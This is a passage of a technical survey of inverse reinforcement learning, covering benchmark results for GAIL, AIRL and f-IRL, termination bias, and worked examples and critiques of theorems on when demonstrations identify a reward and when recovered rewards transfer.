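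Orsini and colleagues confirmed the effect on a larger scale. In half of their ten tasks, longer episodes go with better behaviour. Without the absorbing state, GAIL's positive reward did much better than the alternatives on these tasks, but the advantage disappeared once they added the state.

AIRL's guarantee leaves an additive constant in the recovered reward undetermined. On Hopper, this constant can change which behavior is optimal because episodes differ in length. Subtracting a large enough constant from the reward at every step makes falling over immediately the robot's best option.

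### Fixed-length tasks and the imitation library

Another solution is to change the tasks themselves. Seals, a suite of environments by several of the imitation library's developers, contains versions of Hopper, Ant and Walker in which every episode lasts a fixed number of steps, even if the robot falls. An agent can therefore no longer gain or lose reward by changing the length of an episode, so a good score has to come from its behaviour. The suite also always includes the robot's position in the observations.

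Gleave and colleagues benchmarked their library on five of these tasks, running each algorithm five times and collecting about 50 trajectories in each run. AIRL came close to the expert on Half-Cheetah (3444 against 3465), Hopper (2675 against 2631) and Swimmer (276 against 298). It scored far below the expert on Walker (722 against 2673) and Ant (−110 against 2408). A random policy scored −356 on Ant. GAIL did well on all five tasks.

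The Ant result seemed to contradict the original AIRL paper, in which Fu and colleagues reported success on an Ant. Gleave and colleagues note that the earlier paper used a customised version of the robot, while the library uses the standard one. They had no earlier AIRL result for Walker to compare with, and suggest that the algorithm may not work well on it.

A later benchmark, imitation's *Benchmark Summary*, casts doubt on the first explanation. It reports scores from ten runs on newer versions of the same tasks. The table shows scores from both benchmarks on the scale from random (0) to expert (1).

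| Task | AIRL, 2022 | AIRL, later | GAIL, 2022 | GAIL, later | Behaviour cloning, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Hopper | 1.02 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Swimmer | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Walker | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

AIRL now succeeds on Ant without a special robot. HumanCompatibleAI's *Releases*, the library's release notes, lists tuned training settings among the improvements in the first stable version. These settings probably account for much of the change, although the tasks changed too. But AIRL got worse on Half-Cheetah, where its standard deviation across runs was 0.41, so a single run is very weak evidence about the method.

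Behaviour cloning averaged 0.93 over the five tasks in the later benchmark, compared with 0.79 for AIRL and 0.94 for GAIL. Cloning does not learn a reward, so a high imitation score cannot show that a method has found one.

The library has changed little since. According to *Recent Releases of imitation* on ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the latest release is version 1.0.1, from January 2025, and it mostly fixed documentation and tests. In August 2026, imitation's documentation still listed GAIL and AIRL alongside behaviour cloning and DAgger.

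Low scores are also hard to interpret. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank, 2021) gave a range of algorithms the same tuning budget and tested them on four robots in the free physics simulator PyBullet. The demonstrations came from a partially trained SAC agent. On Hopper, the demonstrations averaged 1078, behaviour cloning 1006, AIRL 445 and GAIL 13. On Half-Cheetah, the demonstrations averaged 787, behaviour cloning 509, AIRL 24 and GAIL −863.

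Some of this may be termination bias. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank gave GAIL the same reward formula as AIRL and left out the absorbing state, and a score of 13 on Hopper suggests a robot that falls almost immediately. But their results for Walker suggest another cause. On Walker, they also trained an agent directly on the true reward with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm they used throughout, and it scored 536, about half of the demonstrations' 1107. GAIL and AIRL scored 281 and 322. Even with a perfectly recovered reward, this learner would not have matched its expert, so the imitation score partly measures how good the reinforcement learning is.

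### Diagnostic tasks

It is hard to tell which of these causes is at work on a simulated robot. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built ten small tasks for *DERAIL*, each testing for one kind of failure. They calculated the optimal policy by value iteration in tasks with discrete states and wrote the expert by hand in the others, so the quality of the demonstrations is not in doubt. They ran each algorithm 15 times per task and left most settings at their defaults.

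Two tasks test for termination bias. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states for up to ten steps, or go to a third state that ends the episode. In EarlyTerm+ every step earns +1, so the agent should keep going, and in EarlyTerm− every step earns −1, so it should stop. Freire and colleagues ran three implementations of GAIL. Two, from the libraries imitation and Stable Baselines, matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third, from the code published with AIRL, did the reverse. A researcher who ran only one of the two tasks could have concluded that GAIL works perfectly or that it does not work at all, depending on the implementation.

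Implementations of AIRL also performed differently. On Parabola, where the agent must trace a curve by adjusting its height at each step, the imitation library's version came close to the expert, while the original code did worse than random.

InitShift shows that a learned reward can favour an action merely because the expert took it. The agent goes left or right twice and ends at one of four leaves. The expert goes right both times and reaches the best leaf, worth 2. The learner, however, starts one step down the left branch, where going left earns 1 and going right earns −1. The demonstrations contain nothing about these two leaves, so no method could infer from them which is better. Methods that learned state-action rewards did worse than random because their rewards favoured going right, as the expert always had. State-only methods did not learn this preference and performed closer to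 random.

In LargestSum, the agent sees 50 numbers and must say whether the first or second half has the larger sum. The reward depends on the answer, which is an action, so a state-only reward cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. As expected, state-only AIRL performed poorly on this task. Across the suite, state-action AIRL scored higher than the state-only version on most tasks.

RiskyPath tests how methods handle outcomes that depend partly on chance. A safe route reaches the goal in two steps, while a shortcut has a 50% chance of reaching it in one and a 50% chance of leading to a penalty of 100. The 2008 maximum-entropy method did badly because its model treats a lucky trajectory as something the expert could have chosen. Maximum causal entropy, a later version that accounts for chance, did well. GAIL and AIRL also avoided the problem, since they score single steps rather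 than whole trajectories.

### Trained experts and human demonstrators

Orsini and colleagues asked whether the results of such benchmarks carry over to human experts. They trained over 500,000 agents while varying more than 50 design choices. They had demonstrations from both a trained agent and a person for two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated five-fingered hand.

The best choices depended on whether the demonstrations came from RL-trained agents or humans. AIRL's reward formula did best with RL-trained experts once episode endings were handled properly, while GAIL's did better with human experts. Giving the discriminator the expert's actions improved results on most tasks with RL-trained experts but worsened them with human experts. Human data also called for smaller discriminators and more measures against overfitting.

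Orsini and colleagues suspect that the reason lies in the divergences the two formulas minimise. AIRL's formula minimises the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, which puts an infinite penalty on visiting a state the expert never visits. GAIL's minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which never exceeds log 2. A learner that can match its expert exactly avoids the infinite penalty, but an exact match may be impossible in these tasks. The human demonstrators decided when they had finished, while the learner's episodes always last 200 steps. People also pause to think, and their next action may depend on more than the current state. No policy of the form π(a|s) can reproduce that dependence.

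The human demonstrators may not have been pursuing the reward used to score the learners. The door task gives the highest reward when the door is fully open, but a person might reasonably stop a little before that. A recovered reward that differed from the official one could then describe more accurately what the person wanted. This question does not arise with a trained expert, because it was trained on the official reward.

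Orsini and colleagues acknowledge that two tasks are weak evidence for a general rule. *SynthDemo-RL* (2026), a more recent study of robot control models, confirms that successful demonstrations are not interchangeable. It compared human demonstrations with an equal number of synthetic ones, all successful, that a language model had helped to generate. Models trained on the synthetic set succeeded 56.7 per cent of the time, against 97.7 per cent for those trained on the human set. Neither set came from an expert trained by reinforcement learning, so the size of that gap does not carry over to the benchmarks here.

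In benchmarks with trained experts, researchers can also use the true reward to choose settings, an advantage they lack in real applications. Orsini and colleagues scored every configuration by the true reward and reported the 95th percentile, roughly the result of trying 13 random configurations and keeping the best. How they rescaled the observations often changed the score more than which reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm they used. Someone working from human demonstrations, with no true reward, would have to find good settings another way.

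## Why demonstrations in one environment leave the reward undetermined

Even the dynamics and the expert's exact policy together do not determine the reward, because many different rewards lead to the same behaviour.

### What a fully known policy fixes

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe this family exactly. Pick any function V of the state. For a soft-optimal expert with policy π, exactly one reward produces both that policy and V as its value function:

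r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')]

Here E[V(s')] is the expected value of V at the state that follows action a in state s. Under this reward, Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s')] = log π(a|s) + V(s). Since the action probabilities add up to 1, the logarithm of the sum of exp Q over all actions is V(s). So V is the soft value function, and exp(Q − V) equals π.

Setting V to zero gives the log π reward from the Background section, and setting it to the expert's real value function gives the true reward. Other choices of V can give absurd rewards. For the robot with a hall and a charging dock, let V be 10 in the hall and 0 at the dock. The formula then assigns 9.66 to moving from the hall to the dock, −0.24 to staying in the hall, −0.34 to staying at the dock and −10.24 to leaving it. The hall now has the higher value, but a soft-optimal robot still chooses the dock 71 per cent of the time. We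 cannot tell from its behaviour whether it is rewarded for being at the dock or for making the trip.

The policy leaves the value of V undetermined in each state. In the random environments of Fu and colleagues, which have 16 states and 4 actions, a perfectly known policy provides only 48 independent numbers from which to determine 64 rewards.

Two rewards have the same soft-optimal policy if and only if they differ by Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s')] for some function Φ. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) traces this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it for discrete choice models in 2002.

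A strictly optimal expert reveals even less. If it always takes one action in each state, then any positive reward for that action and zero for the others will explain its behavior, as Cao and colleagues point out. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) study the set of all rewards that fit, which theorists call the feasible set. They also define a version for experts that fall short of the optimum by a known margin, which better describes a neural network after a limited training run. Allowing for any shortfall up to that margin can only add rewards to the set.

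### A reward that fails when the exits change places

The ambiguity does harm only when the environment changes.

An agent starts at S and goes to either A or B. In training, A leads to a goal G, which gives a reward of 1 on entry, and B leads to a dead end, which gives no reward. With γ = 0.9, A has a value of 1, B has a value of 0 and S has a value of 0.9. Going to A therefore has a Q-value of 0.9 and an advantage of 0, while going to B has a Q-value of 0 and an advantage of −0.9. A and B each have only one available action, so that action has an advantage of 0.

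In the training environment, an agent trained with these advantages as its reward goes to A, which is optimal. If the exits are swapped so that A leads to the dead end and B to the goal, the advantage reward still totals 0 for the route through A and −0.9 for the route through B. An agent trained on it therefore goes to A and earns a true return of 0, whereas an agent trained on the true reward goes to B and earns 0.9.

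The same problem arises with a soft-optimal expert. Its log probabilities at S are −0.34 and −1.24, the same 0.9 apart, so a soft-optimal agent trained on them would still pick A 71 per cent of the time after the swap. The agent would not detect the swap at S, because both actions still lead to the same next states and only their later consequences have changed.

### Two ways to store a shaping term

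The advantage reward is the true reward after potential shaping, with the value function as the potential. Two papers appear to disagree about whether such shaping is harmful. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) treats two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by potential shaping and a positive scale factor, because such rewards have the same optimal policies under all dynamics and from all starting states. Fu and colleagues argue that a shaped reward can fail when the dynamics change.

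Both are right, because they store the shaping term differently. The table shows the two versions for the A/B example. The potentials are 0.9 at S, 1 at the goal A, and 0 at the dead end B.

| Step | True reward | Shaping depends on s and s' | Shaping folded into s and a |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S to B | 0 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| A to goal (training) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B to dead end (training) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
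| A to dead end (after the swap) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| B to goal (after the swap) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Return through A after the swap** | 0 | −0.9 | 0 |
| **Return through B after the swap** | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |

Gleave and colleagues keep the term as γΦ(s') − Φ(s), where s' is the state the agent actually reaches. After the swap, leaving A leads to the dead end and a penalty of 1, so the agent correctly prefers B. Both returns in that column are lower than the true ones by 0.9, the potential at S. This holds in any environment because the telescoping sum from the Background section doesn't depend on the dynamics.

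In Fu and colleagues' example, the reward depends only on the state and action, so writing the shaping term in that form requires filling in the next state from the training dynamics. In training, leaving A led to the goal, so the reward for leaving A is fixed at 0 and stays 0 even when leaving A leads somewhere else.

Cao and colleagues note that, as long as the dynamics stay fixed, a reward on (s, a, s') can always be replaced without loss of generality by its average over the next state, which is a reward on (s, a). An agent retrained in the original environment would therefore do equally well with either reward.

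In AIRL's formula, f = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s), the two h terms depend on the state the agent actually reaches, so if g and h were exact, f would transfer as well as g alone. Transfer is at risk when g can also depend on the action, because g can then compensate for any error in h.

### Disentangled rewards and linked states

Fu and colleagues call a recovered reward r' disentangled, with respect to the true reward r and a set of dynamics, if both rewards have the same optimal policy under every dynamics T in the set:

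π*(a|s) for r' and T = π*(a|s) for r and T

The folded reward in the table fails this test as soon as the set includes the swapped exits.

Fu and colleagues give two theorems for the case where the true reward is state-only. Theorem 5.1 relies on a condition from AIRL's recovery proof that they call decomposability. Two states are linked if both can follow the same state, and decomposability requires every pair of states to be linked directly or through a chain of such links. Under this condition, if the recovered reward is state-only and gives the same soft-optimal policy as the true reward in one environment, it is disentangled for all dynamics.

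The A/B environment is not decomposable. Only A leads to the goal and only B leads to the dead end, so nothing links the goal to the dead end or to A. Even a state-only reward can therefore fail there. A reward of 1 for being at A explains the expert exactly as well as a reward of 1 for entering the goal, but after the swap, a new agent trained on the reward for A goes the wrong way.

A less contrived failure occurs on a chessboard. Suppose an agent must step to a neighbouring square on every turn, so that it alternates between black and white. The squares it can reach in one step all share a colour, so black squares are linked only to black ones and white only to white. A construction by Cao and colleagues adds 0.9 to the reward on every black square and subtracts 1 on every white square. With γ = 0.9, each bonus cancels the discounted penalty that follows it, so the change does not affect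 which policy is best. But if a new version of the task lets the agent stand still, it can collect an extra 0.9 on every turn by staying on a black square.

Letting the agent stand still during training would have prevented this, because each square would then be linked to its neighbours. Fu and colleagues give the same remedy for any environment in which the agent can keep moving between all states. They state that all the environments in their experiments satisfy the condition, and *f-IRL*, which reuses both theorems, calls it mild. But Gleave and Toyer warn that many environments are random or not fully linked, and Kang adds that deterministic systems with little branching routinely fail to meet the condition.

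Theorem 5.2 is a converse, showing that a reward disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only. To prove it, Fu and colleagues use a loop in which action a leads from S to A, action b leads from S to B, and both A and B lead back to S. The true reward is +1 at A and −1 at B. With no discounting, moving these rewards one step earlier, onto actions a and b, does not change the best policy. But if a and b then swap destinations, an agent optimizing the moved reward keeps choosing a and receives a true reward of −1 on every round trip.

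The theorem is correct for rewards that depend on the state and action, and it has an even shorter proof. In an environment where actions have no effect, a state-only true reward makes all actions equally good, so a disentangled reward cannot favour any of them. But Fu and colleagues state the theorem for rewards that may also depend on the next state, and in that form it is false. The reward r(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) is not state-only, but it has the right optimal policy under all dynamics, as the equivalence used by Gleave and colleagues implies.

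### Where Theorem 5.1 breaks down

The proof of Theorem 5.1 starts by writing the recovered reward as r(s) + φ(s). Both rewards give the same soft-optimal policy, so their Q-functions differ by some function f of the state alone. A few lines of algebra then give

φ(s) = γE[f(s')] − f(s) for every state s and action a

The left side does not depend on the action, so E[f(s')] must be the same for every action in a given state. Fu and colleagues conclude that f must have the same value at every possible next state, and the links then make f constant everywhere. This is correct if each action has only one possible next state, because the average is then just the value of f at that state. It doesn't follow if outcomes are random, because the averages can be equal even when f differs between the next states.

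A two-state chain shows the gap. Whatever the agent does, its next state is X or Y with equal probability. X can lead to both, so the chain is decomposable. But actions have no effect, so a soft-optimal expert chooses evenly among them under any state-only reward whatsoever. Say the true reward is 0 in both states and the learner returns 1 for X and 0 for Y. With γ = 0.9, the equation holds with f(X) = −5.5 and f(Y) = −4.5, whose average is −5:

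- At X: 0.9 × (−5) + 5.5 = 1
- At Y: 0.9 × (−5) + 4.5 = 0

The learner meets every premise of the theorem, but its reward will mislead any agent that can choose between X and Y. Cao and colleagues make the same objection using an environment with only one action. They write that Fu and colleagues do not state precisely what role actions play, and that on some readings the condition is too weak for the result.

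Even when actions have an effect, demonstrations may not determine the reward. Suppose there are three states, low, middle and high. From any of them, a safe action leads to the middle, and a gamble leads to low or high with equal probability. All three states are linked, but the expert's choices show only whether the middle is better than the average of low and high, not which of those two is better. Let f be 0, 1 and 2 for low, middle and high. Its average is 1 after either action, so adding f(s) − 0.9 to the reward changes no choice, even though it raises the reward of high by 2 relative to low.

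### The repaired condition

These examples suggest that the condition should have required a function f to be constant whenever E[f(s')] is the same for all actions in every state.

This condition is sufficient to determine a state-only reward up to a constant. If two state-only rewards explain the same policy, their difference is Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s')] for some function Φ. Because this difference depends only on s, E[Φ(s')] cannot vary with the action. The condition then implies that Φ is a constant c, so the rewards differ by (1 − γ)c in every state.

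This condition is also necessary. Suppose some non-constant f has the same average next-state value under every action. Then r(s) + f(s) − γE[f(s')] is another state-only reward for the same policy. The added term, f(s) − γE[f(s')], is at least (1 − γ) max f at the state where f is largest, and at most (1 − γ) min f where f is smallest. The term is therefore not constant, and we cannot tell from the data which reward is true.

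Cao and colleagues prove this result in the language of matrices, and Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put it as a test that a computer can run. Write the transition probabilities for each action as a matrix, subtract each of the other matrices from that of one chosen action, and stack the differences. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if the rank of the stack (its number of independent rows) is one less than the number of states. The results for this section's examples are:

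| Environment | States | Rank needed | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and dock | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| X and Y, actions without effect | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Low, middle, high | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A third action that always leads to the high state would raise the last rank to 2 and make the reward identifiable. This fits another result by Cao and colleagues, that decomposability is enough if dynamics are deterministic, or if each state has as many actions with linearly independent outcome probabilities as it has possible next states. The random environments of Fu and colleagues should also almost always pass the rank test, because their four actions give 48 rows of differences for 16 states. This is consistent with AIRL's success there.

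Even in an environment that passes the test, random dynamics can prevent AIRL's f from matching the advantage exactly. Kang discusses a variant by Zhan, Wu and colleagues that removes this mismatch by replacing h(s') with its average under a learned model of the dynamics. The variant still requires the environment to satisfy the repaired condition.

This assumes that some state-only reward fits the expert. Cao and colleagues show that this is a demanding assumption, because a single function V has to account for the expert's preferences between actions in every state at once. Suppose each move carries an energy penalty of 0.2. In the hall, the penalty makes the robot less likely to move, so the dock seems less valuable than it is. At the dock, it makes the robot more likely to stay, so the dock seems more valuable than it is. The two estimates of the difference in value between the hall and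 the dock are 0.44 apart, and no state-only reward fits both. Half-Cheetah's action penalty causes the same problem. Cao and colleagues suggest using the least-squares fit for V, which makes the reward depend on the action as little as possible.

### The rank condition of Zhang, Zhou and Zhou

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object to the decomposability condition for a different reason. They consider it too restrictive and hard to verify, and propose a rank condition of their own. Let P be the matrix of probabilities of going from each state to each other state under the optimal policy, and let I be the identity matrix. Their condition is

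rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

where |S| is the number of states. They present it as necessary and sufficient for AIRL's reward to transfer when γ is close to 1.

Unlike the test of Rolland and colleagues, this one does not compare actions. P contains only their average, weighted by how often the policy takes each one. The proof starts from the same equation for φ as Theorem 5.1 and averages it over the policy's actions, which gives

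(γP − I)f = φ

with f and φ as lists of one number per state. Zhang and colleagues then solve this equation with zero on the right-hand side. They show that under the rank condition the solutions approach constants as γ approaches 1, and conclude that f is constant and therefore φ is too.

But putting zero on the right-hand side assumes that φ is zero, so that the recovered reward equals the true one. The proof was meant to establish that equality, up to a constant. With φ unknown, the equation excludes nothing, because γP − I is invertible whenever γ is below 1, so every φ has a matching f. The averaging has also removed the only useful constraint, that E[f(s')] must be equal for all actions.

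In the two-state chain, every entry of P is ½, so P − I has −½ on the diagonal and ½ elsewhere. P − I has rank 1, as the condition requires, but any state-only reward still fits the expert. Moving γ closer to 1 does not help. For the wrong reward of 1 at X and 0 at Y, f(X) and f(Y) differ by 1 for every γ, so f never approaches a constant.

The condition is not necessary either. A three-state example in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper by Zhang and colleagues, shows why. From the middle state, the agent stays or moves to either of two end states, each with probability ⅓, and it can never leave an end state. P − I has rank 1 instead of 2, so they conclude that AIRL cannot recover a disentangled reward here. That is true if the three outcomes are pure chance. But suppose each outcome results from a separate deterministic action, and a soft-optimal expert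 chooses the three actions equally often. The expert's indifference then shows that all three states have the same value, and hence the same reward. P is identical in both cases, so no condition on P alone can distinguish them.

### The random-matrix argument

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou next ask whether their condition is likely to hold when the transition matrix P is unknown. They draw each row of P from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which treats every set of next-state probabilities as equally likely. Using random matrix theory, they show that P − I has one singular value of 0 and that, with high probability, the others are within order |S|^(−1/4) of 1. Since the rank of a matrix is its number of non-zero singular values, the condition holds with high probability in large environments. Their simulations with 900 and 2,500 states show the same pattern.

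Under a flat distribution, the agent can move from any state to any other in one step, with a probability of roughly 1/|S| each. Every row of P is then close to uniform, so P − I is close to −I in all but one direction.

In robot and maze environments, by contrast, an agent can reach only nearby states in one step. Suppose an agent wanders at random along a corridor of 100 cells, moving one cell left or right at each step and staying put when it hits an end wall. P − I still has rank 99, but its smallest non-zero singular value is about 0.0005, far below 1. Such small values matter because a system that barely meets its rank condition magnifies any error in the estimated policy, as Cao and colleagues warn about their own linear systems. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou extend their result to environments with some obstacles, and report that the singular values move further from 1 as the barrier in a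 simulated maze gets wider. But their proof allows for only a limited number of such changes, while in a corridor almost every entry in every row of P is zero.

They conclude that AIRL's framework is not to blame for poor transfer and turn to the reinforcement learning algorithms used with it. The random-matrix result cannot support that conclusion, even if it is accurate about singular values. A large random chain in which actions have no effect would satisfy the rank condition just as reliably, but its expert's demonstrations would reveal nothing about a state-only reward.

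### Other information that fixes the reward

The learner is short of one number per state, and economists often supply those numbers directly. They assume that they know the reward for one action in each state, which Kang calls the anchor action. In John Rust's well-known model of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, whose cost is part of the model. Rearranging the formula for r(s, a) at the anchor action a₀ gives

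V(s) = r(s, a₀) − log π(a₀|s) + γE[V(s')]

Everything on the right is known except V, and the equation has only one solution. For the robot, suppose we know that the reward is 0 for staying in the hall and 1 for leaving the dock. The first reward gives V(hall) = 1.24 + 0.9 V(hall), so V(hall) is 12.4. The second gives V(dock) = 1 + 1.24 + 0.9 × 12.4 = 13.4. The remaining two rewards follow from the formula. Unlike AIRL's approach, this works for action-dependent rewards and random dynamics, but it requires knowing the anchor rewards.

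A deadline can also help determine the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that if a task ends after a fixed number of steps, the final payoff is known and the reward does not change over time, then an expert's behaviour can reveal the reward up to a constant. The agent must also be able to reach every state, and its actions must lead to sufficiently varied paths. Suppose the robot's task ends with no final payoff. Only the immediate reward matters on the last step, so if the robot chooses evenly between staying and moving, both must earn the same reward. With two steps left, it moves from the hall to the dock 71 per cent of the time, which shows that it will earn 1 more at the dock than in the hall on the last step. Together, these observations determine all four rewards up to a constant.

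The expert's policy must depend on how much time is left, though. A fixed episode length alone does not ensure this, because a policy network that receives only the robot's current state responds to a given state the same way on the last step as on the first.

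## Training a new agent on the recovered reward

The theory in the previous section assumes that the expert's policy is known exactly. Deep inverse reinforcement learning instead fits a neural network to a limited set of trajectories, and the recovered reward can fail even in the environment where it was learned. The retraining test checks for this by training a new agent from scratch on the frozen reward.

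Any reward that fits the expert exactly would pass this test, even log π(a|s). A failure therefore means the reward fits the expert badly somewhere, or the new agent's training did not find the behaviour the reward favours.

### Why good imitation can leave a bad reward

In adversarial training, the reward and the policy change together. Each version of the reward corrects the current policy's mistakes, and the policy's weights retain those corrections after the reward changes. A new agent trains only on the final version of the reward, which the algorithm fitted mostly to near-expert behaviour.

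Suppose the robot can also enter a cellar, which has no true reward and which the expert never visits. At first, GAIL's learner enters the cellar by accident. The discriminator learns that only the learner goes there, so the reward there drops to almost zero and the learner stays away. Neither the expert's data nor the learner's then includes the cellar, so the discriminator's output there can drift as the network trains on data from other places.

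Suppose the discriminator D ends training at 0.5 in the hall and at the dock, but at 0.8 in the cellar. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is then 0.69 in the first two places and 1.61 in the cellar. The trained learner never goes back to the cellar, so its imitation score stays perfect. A new agent finds the cellar by exploring at random. With γ = 0.9, staying there is worth 16.1 under the recovered reward, compared with 6.9 for staying at the dock, so the agent stays in the cellar and earns no true reward.

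The reward can also end up flat, rather than too high, in states the expert never visits. The expert's behaviour is still optimal, but an untrained agent gets no signal about which way to go. To address this, Fu and colleagues train the discriminator on the learner's last 20 rounds of samples, but this only delays both problems if training lasts much longer than 20 rounds.

### f-IRL's stationary reward

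*f-IRL* introduces a method of the same name that aims for a single reward that stays fixed once the learner matches the expert. The reward is state-only, and each round has three steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward with SAC.
2. Train an ordinary classifier on the states that the expert and the learner visit, and use its output to estimate the ratio ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s).
3. Adjust the reward so that the learner's distribution of states moves closer to the expert's.

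The third step uses an exact formula for the gradient of a divergence L between the two distributions:

∇L = (1/αT) cov( Σ h(ρ_E(sₜ)/ρ_π(sₜ)), Σ ∇r(sₜ) )

Here T is the number of steps, α is the weight on entropy, and the covariance is over the learner's trajectories. The function h depends on the divergence, and for the forward Kullback-Leibler divergence, h(u) = −u. The first sum is therefore lowest on trajectories through states that the expert visits more than the learner does, and gradient descent raises the reward of those states.

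In an episode of one move, the expert ends at the dock 71 per cent of the time and the learner 50 per cent. The expert-to-learner ratios are 1.42 for the dock and 0.58 for the hall. With α = 1, the gradient is −0.21 for the dock's reward and +0.21 for the hall's, so the update raises the dock's reward and lowers the hall's. The updates stop when the learner also reaches the dock 71 per cent of the time, which requires the dock's reward to be 0.9 higher than the hall's.

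At that point every ratio is 1, which would make GAIL's reward flat. In f-IRL the ratio only determines the next change to the reward, so the reward stops changing and keeps the difference of 0.9.

This argument assumes a fully trained policy in every round. But f-IRL continues from the previous round's policy and trains it for only ten episodes between reward updates, so its reward could still drift in places the learner has stopped visiting.

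The retraining test used SAC, which had also trained the experts. The table shows the new agents' true returns as a share of the expert's, with rewards learned from one expert trajectory. The f-IRL rows average the results of three versions, each using a different divergence. The maximum-entropy method is a neural-network version of the 2008 method. It raises the reward on states the expert visits and lowers it on states the learner visits.

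| Method | Score | Hopper | Walker | Half-Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-IRL | Imitation | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| f-IRL | Retraining | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| Maximum entropy | Imitation | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Maximum entropy | Retraining | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| AIRL | Imitation | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| AIRL | Retraining | – | – | −0.03 | – |

New agents trained on the f-IRL and maximum-entropy rewards did about as well as the policies trained alongside those rewards. They did better on Ant, but this may be chance, since the maximum-entropy imitation runs on Ant had a mean of 3179 and a standard deviation of 2721.

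The recovered rewards worked on Half-Cheetah even though they depend only on the state and the true reward includes an action penalty. A learner can ignore that penalty and lose very little. With six joints and torques limited to ±1, the penalty is at most 0.6 per step, or 600 over 1000 steps, and this expert earned more than 12,000.

The table does not settle whether adversarial rewards fail even after good imitation. AIRL had imitated badly before retraining, despite extensive tuning. It ran on SAC, and Orsini and colleagues also found that AIRL's discriminator works poorly with SAC. Another adversarial method did imitate well, reaching 0.94 on Hopper, but the retraining results do not include it.

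### A better sampler and a worse reward

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) reports clear cases where an agent learned a good policy alongside a reward, but the reward could not train another good policy. The rewards were learned from preferences, not demonstrations. Each reward was fitted to pairs of short clips so that the clip labelled as better received a higher total, with labels generated from a known true reward. The clips came from an agent, called the sampler, that trained on the current reward, so the reward depended on data from an agent that was itself improving, as in adversarial imitation.

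One experiment on Half-Cheetah compared sampler training budgets of 1 million and 8 million total steps, with the same number of comparisons. For each budget, ten rewards were learned and five new agents were trained on each reward. The larger budget improved the sampler but lowered the true return of the new agents, so choosing rewards by the sampler's performance alone would have selected the worse ones.

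The likely reason is that with 8 million steps, nearly all the clips showed good running, while the smaller budget produced clips of every quality. A reward fitted only to good running may give poor guidance to an agent that can't yet run. McKinney and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and the effect did not appear when they varied the budget in a 10-by-10 gridworld.

Another of their experiments isolates the cellar problem. In a 20-by-20 grid, a narrow gap connects an inside room, where the agent should stay, to an outside room. They calculated the soft-optimal policy for each recovered reward instead of training new agents, so poor reinforcement learning could not cause a failure. The sampler mostly stayed inside, which left the reward outside almost unconstrained. With a single reward network, some of the new policies did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much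 worse and earned close to nothing, because the network had given spuriously high rewards to places outside that the sampler rarely visited.

These failures disappeared when the reward was the average of an ensemble of five networks, each trained on a different resampling of the comparisons. Every new policy then did at least as well as its sampler. Averaging helps because the networks rarely make the same error. If one network gives an unvisited cell a reward of 15 and the other four give it 0, the average is 3, well below the 10 available inside. The ensemble hardly changed the samplers' own scores, so the improvement appeared only after retraining.

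These results may understate the problem for inverse reinforcement learning. Preference labels cover bad clips as well as good ones, but an expert's trajectories contain no bad behaviour, so the only examples of it come from the learner's own mistakes. McKinney and colleagues did not test whether this makes the problem worse.

### Scoring a reward by the policy it trains

*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes the reward's usefulness for training part of the learning objective. The algorithm first updates the policy on the current reward with PPO. It then measures how far the updated policy's actions are from the expert's in the demonstrated states, the error that behaviour cloning minimises. Finally, it differentiates this error through the policy update and adjusts the reward in the direction that would have brought the updated policy closer to the expert.

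The policy learns only from the reward and never trains on the expert's actions, so the reward has to give useful guidance wherever the policy goes during training. But the policy does not restart between rounds, so the final reward does not have to work for an untrained policy.

Szot and colleagues first tried a task in which a point has five steps to reach the centre of a plane. Four demonstrations approach the centre from different sides. The table shows the average squared distance from the goal at the end of an episode, over three runs. Guided cost learning is the older method that Finn and colleagues connected to GANs. The exact maximum-entropy method does not train a policy alongside its reward.

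| Method | Trained with the reward | New agent, same starts | New agent, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |
| Maximum entropy, exact | – | 0.30 | 0.36 |

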